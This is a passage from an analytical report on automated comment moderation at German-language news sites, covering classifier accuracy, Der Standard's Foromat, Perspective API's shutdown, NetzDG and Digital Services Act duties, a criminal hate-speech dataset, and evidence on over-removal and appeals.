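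In the 2026 Twitter study, GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o, reached high recall on real tweets only with very low precision. Other classifiers in the study often gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but did not attack a protected group. A newspaper that also bans insults would count some of those flags as correct.

The GPT-5.1 result is also less bad for a newspaper than it sounds, because hate was so rare in the German tweets. A model with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of only 9% at the tweets' base rate, but 55% in a forum where 3% of comments are hateful.

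A newsroom can test whether a current model meets these limits by running it on randomly chosen harmless comments from its own forum. If the model flags none of 140 comments, the newsroom can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 2.2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.24%, the model would have to flag none of about 1,250 comments.

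## How do forums and the law limit automatic removal?

At the Viennese newspaper Der Standard, software can publish a comment without human help, but only a moderator can delete one. The EU's Digital Services Act allows a forum to let software remove comments, but the forum has to give the writers a reason and disclose the software's role.

### What the software decides at named outlets

*KOA 16.600/24-009*, a ruling by the Austrian media regulator KommAustria, describes how Der Standard's program, the Foromat, handles the 40,000 to 50,000 posts that arrive each day. The Foromat first makes formal checks, such as whether a post is empty. It then estimates from the text whether the post breaks the forum rules, using what it has learned from moderators' past decisions. It also calculates "a kind of karma" for each writer from their earlier approved and deleted posts. About 75% of posts appear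 within seconds, and moderators check the other 25% by hand.

The karma score gives the Foromat information that classifiers trained only on text lack. It also means that people whose posts moderators have deleted before may have to wait more often, even when the new post is harmless.

According to Der Standard's forum terms, when a moderator deletes a post, the system automatically deletes all the other posts in that thread so that they don't appear out of context. So it also deletes polite replies to an insult.

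The German newspaper Die Welt also uses software to accept comments. Kohls (2024) reports in *Revitalizing the WELT Community* that a new AI model and new rules reduced the share of comments handled by people from 60% in August 2023 to 25% in December. Over roughly the same period, the share of cancelling subscribers who gave the comment section as a reason fell from 22.2% in June to 9.8%. That drop can't be credited to the software alone, because Die Welt had also started telling commenters why it rejected their comments, and its journalists had begun joining the discussions. Kohls, who was the newspaper's head of product, gives no figures on how many comments the software wrongly accepted.

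Other accounts come from companies that sell moderation software. Utopia Analytics quotes the head of community at Krone.at, the website of Austria's largest newspaper, who says the site receives over half a million comments a month and used to check them all by hand. Utopia Analytics also says that the Swiss news outlet 20 Minuten needed 15 to 20 moderators before it automated the work. The broadcaster RTL uses conversario's software for about 1.5 million social media comments a month, and an RTL manager tells conversario that the software saves a lot of time. These accounts are advertisements, so they are better evidence of the moderation workload than of the software's accuracy.

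It is unclear whether the Rheinische Post still has a person check every comment. *From call centres to newsroom tools* (Henriksson, 2025) describes how the publisher uses AI to answer customers' calls and reorganise delivery shifts, but does not mention comments.

Some newsrooms put more effort into encouraging good comments. Deutschlandradio's *Dialog gestalten* (2026) describes moderators who delete hateful comments and answer false claims, but also thank people for useful contributions and put commenters in touch with one another. Der Standard has a second program that suggests valuable posts for moderators to pin to the top of a discussion. OFAI's *De-escalation Bot* reports that pinning them improved the discussions.

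Stricter filtering alone may not improve comments. *Deliberative Kommentarqualität auf Social Media*, a study of 4,062 social media comments, found that the topic and the platform can influence comment quality, but that a stricter AI word filter had no measurable influence. Automation may instead affect how many discussions a newsroom can host. Rajadesingan reports in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that the New York Times opened comment sections on more articles after it adopted AI-assisted moderation, although the increase was smaller for contentious social issues.

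### Perspective closes at the end of 2026

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool. Sites that use Perspective will need a replacement, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to one.

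There is no official successor. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users are advised to switch to general language models. One forum operator objects that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community, and another participant recommends a newer version.

A site that switches can't keep its old threshold and has to set a new one on its own German comments.

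Researchers will also lose a common tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that studied or used Perspective API. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions. Once it closes, nobody will be able to rerun the tests of its German scores or find out what caused the repeated values.

### From the NetzDG to the Digital Services Act

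From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal content generally within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million, but the law set no fine for removing lawful comments, so critics expected platforms to delete too much. The law exempted newspapers' own comment sections.

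The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, and Germany repealed most of the NetzDG that May. Other laws define what is illegal. According to RTR's *KDD Jahresbericht 2024*, the Act regulates how platforms behave and gives their users rights.

Which duties apply depends on the type and size of the service:

| Article | Main duty | Larger newspaper's comment section | Independent forum run by a small firm | Very large social network |
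|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain the moderation rules and tools in the terms of use | yes | yes | yes |
| 15 | Publish a yearly report, including the accuracy of automated tools | yes | no | yes |
| 16 | Let people report illegal content | yes | yes | yes |
| 17 | Give users reasons for removing their content | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | Handle complaints about removals | no | no | yes |
| 21 | Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | no | no | yes |
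| 42 | Report twice a year, with accuracy figures for each EU language | no | no | yes |

A small firm has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Very large platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 14 requires the terms to cover "algorithmic decision-making and human review" and requires services to consider users' fundamental rights when enforcing their rules.

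The newspaper column follows the Austrian regulator's reading of the law. Under Recital 13 of the Act, a newspaper's comment section could be a minor feature of a service whose main purpose is publishing news. In that case, it counts as a hosting service but not as an online platform, so Articles 20 and 21 don't apply. Social networks are online platforms, so a reader whose comment Facebook removes has more formal rights than one whose comment Der Standard removes.

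### What counts as a reason?

KommAustria applied Article 17 to Der Standard after users complained that the newspaper had deleted posts and blocked an account with no explanation beyond "Verstoß gegen Forenregeln" ("breach of forum rules").

Der Standard argued that its moderators couldn't write detailed explanations because they deleted 13,000 posts a week. It also argued that its terms already described the Foromat, which only sorted posts and never deleted them.

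The regulator accepted standardised wording but found that each notice must name the rule and briefly explain how the post broke it. The notice must also mention any software that picked out the post, even when a person made the final decision. Finally, it must tell the writer about any legal remedies, which for a newspaper forum include at least the courts. Der Standard's notices failed on all three points between 17 February and 30 June 2024. The newspaper reported in July that it had changed them.

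A score alone, such as "Toxicity: 0.83", would not meet this standard because it includes no rule or explanation. A forum that automated its deletions would need a system that can identify the rule a comment broke.

### Why reported error rates are hard to compare

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and "the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms to give these indicators separately for each official EU language, including German. "Rate of error" can refer to several different measures.

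Suppose a platform's software checks one million German comments. It removes 10,000, of which 1,000 were acceptable, and leaves up 2,000 that break the rules. Of the people whose comments it removed, 300 complain and 60 get their comments back.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all comments | 3,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| Removals reversed after a complaint | 60 of 10,000 | 0.6% |
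| Wrong removals among all removals | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% |
| Successful complaints | 60 of 300 | 20% |

The system is the same in every row. A platform could halve the second figure by making its complaint form harder to find. The third figure is the most useful to writers, but the platform has to check a random sample of removals to estimate it.

The Commission has introduced a common reporting template for data from July 2025 onwards. This makes the reports easier to compare, but each platform still judges errors by its own rules. Also, if a platform counts millions of easily recognised spam comments together with a few thousand disputed insults, its average error rate is a poor guide to how often it misjudges insults.

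Small services' reports can also be uninformative about moderation mistakes when they record no complaints. The German parenting forum Rund ums Baby reported blocking 30 accounts for clearly illegal content, with no complaints and no reversed decisions. Its moderators may have made no mistakes, or they may have made some that nobody complained about.

### Toxic comments are often legal

German criminal law has no offence called hate speech. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance*, Kums, Meyer and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted 1,190 comments by the sections of the criminal code they might violate. Six public prosecutors labelled 351 of them, and two groups of students and academic staff labelled the other 839. *BoTox-Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (2025) adds that the Frankfurt prosecutor's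 office had trained the annotators intensively.

| Category | Sections of the criminal code | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and symbols of banned organisations | 86, 86a | 188 |
| Incitement, threats and approval of crimes | 111, 126, 130, 131, 140 | 215 |
| Insult, malicious gossip and abuse of religions | 166, 185, 186 | 221 |
| Presumably legal | | 648 |

A comment can belong to more than one of the three criminal categories. More than half of the comments belong to none, although the researchers had mainly looked for illegal ones. They chose 765 real posts because they or earlier annotators thought them potentially criminal. At least 223 of these posts must have been labeled legal, even if all 300 posts chosen as legal and all 125 comments written by a language model were too. Judged by the final labels, people without legal training had therefore wrongly suspected a crime in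 at least 29% of the 765 posts.

Calling another user's answer "hirnlos" ("mindless") and stupid is legal, but calling a user a disgusting fat pig is a criminal insult. "Ausländer/Türken/Muslime raus!" ("Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!") is generally legal on its own, though it would be hate speech under many definitions in this field. Conversely, a comment that combines the Hitler salute with a declaration of love for Germany is illegal, but it insults nobody and may have none of the features that made a comment toxic in GermEval 2021.

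The two trained groups of annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.608 and 0.811 before they discussed their disagreements. The second group had far more banned symbols and far fewer insults to label, which may explain its better agreement, since a banned slogan is easier to recognise than the point at which criticism becomes an insult. The researchers left out comments on which a group couldn't agree. One of these praised an attack on police officers, and the annotators would have needed to know which attack the writer meant.

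Kums and colleagues then tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each comment, a program found similar labelled examples and put them in the prompt. With ten examples, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.85. Adding descriptions of the legal categories lowered this to 0.69, perhaps because the examples conveyed the prosecutors' standard better than the descriptions did.

That is a good score for a difficult task, but it doesn't justify automatic removal. Nearly half of the comments in the data were potentially criminal. The share is far lower in an ordinary forum, so many more of the flags there would be wrong. The data also left out the hardest cases. GermEval's 2026 task on defamation covers only one part of the same legal problem.

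### Did the law cause too many removals?

According to their own figures, the platforms didn't delete everything people reported under the NetzDG. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed or blocked about 27% of the 214,827 items reported to it, Twitter acted on about 11% of 264,818 complaints, and Facebook removed 362 of 1,704 reported posts. These figures don't rule out that many of the removed posts were lawful.

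*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German tweets with tweets that the law did not cover. Hate declined in tweets on migration, while tweets on other topics showed no comparable change. This is some evidence against a broad chilling effect, but the study measured the tweets that remained online, so it couldn't count lawful tweets that had disappeared.

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, a 2024 report by the research centre The Future of Free Speech, examined deleted comments. Legal experts judged 99.7% of those from German Facebook pages and 98.9% of those from German YouTube channels to be lawful.

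These percentages combine several kinds of deletion, so they don't prove massive over-removal. The platform, the page's owner or the writer may have deleted a comment, and the deleted comments may include spam, which is usually lawful. The figures show that most deletions had little to do with illegality, but not how many of the deleted comments broke the platform's rules or whether the NetzDG caused the deletions.

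Websites can legitimately delete lawful comments. Der Standard's rules forbid mocking people's names, going off topic and swearing, none of which is generally a crime. In *Faire Moderation*, Wannenmacher (2026) defends a similar policy at the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama, which deletes insults and refuses to debate false claims endlessly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook may remove lawful posts under its own rules, as long as it informs the writers, lets them respond and then reconsiders the removal.

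To measure over-removal, researchers need to check separately whether each deleted comment was lawful and whether it complied with the forum's rules. If it was lawful and complied with the rules, removing it was a clear mistake. If it was lawful but broke a published rule, the dispute is about whether the rule is justified.

*Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Meta employees accuse the company's AI moderation of wrongly deleting content. Employees can see errors that outsiders can't, but their accounts aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common such errors are.

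### Do appeals and human review correct the mistakes?

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and challenge. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to a platform, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can also turn to a certified dispute body, but its decision isn't binding. In *User-Rights-Co-CEO über KI-Moderation in sozialen Medien* (2026), Niklas Eder of User Rights, one such body, says that platforms' decisions are sometimes quite clearly wrong. His organisation sees only cases that users thought worth disputing, so its experience doesn't show how often removals in general are wrong.

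The dispute bodies also apply different standards. In 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, tested several of them in a study it describes as unrepresentative. It submitted only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe because that body checks whether content breaks a platform's rules, not whether it is illegal.

People who want a newspaper to delete a comment can also face obstacles. In January 2026, someone complained to KommAustria, the Austrian regulator, that Der Standard had left up a post they considered racist. KommAustria (2026) rejected the complaint because the person hadn't corrected defects in the application, so it never ruled on the post.

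Human review before deletion protects writers who would never appeal, but only if moderators are willing to disagree with the software. Der Standard's moderators appear to be. If the Foromat holds back 25% of 40,000 to 50,000 posts a day, they check about 70,000 to 88,000 a week. They delete 13,000 a week, so they must release at least four in five of the posts they check. The share may be higher, because some of the deleted posts were probably already public when readers reported them.

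This is evidence that moderators don't blindly follow the Foromat, but it could still influence close decisions. Some posts that the software didn't flag also reach the moderators because an editor has ordered a check of the whole discussion.

A newsroom could measure the software's influence on moderators directly by adding randomly chosen posts that the software had approved to their queue, unmarked. Moderators would see the software's assessment for only a random half of all the posts. If they deleted more of the posts the software had flagged when they could see the assessment, they would be deferring to it to some extent. A second group could then judge the same posts without seeing the assessment to establish whether the extra deletions were mistakes.
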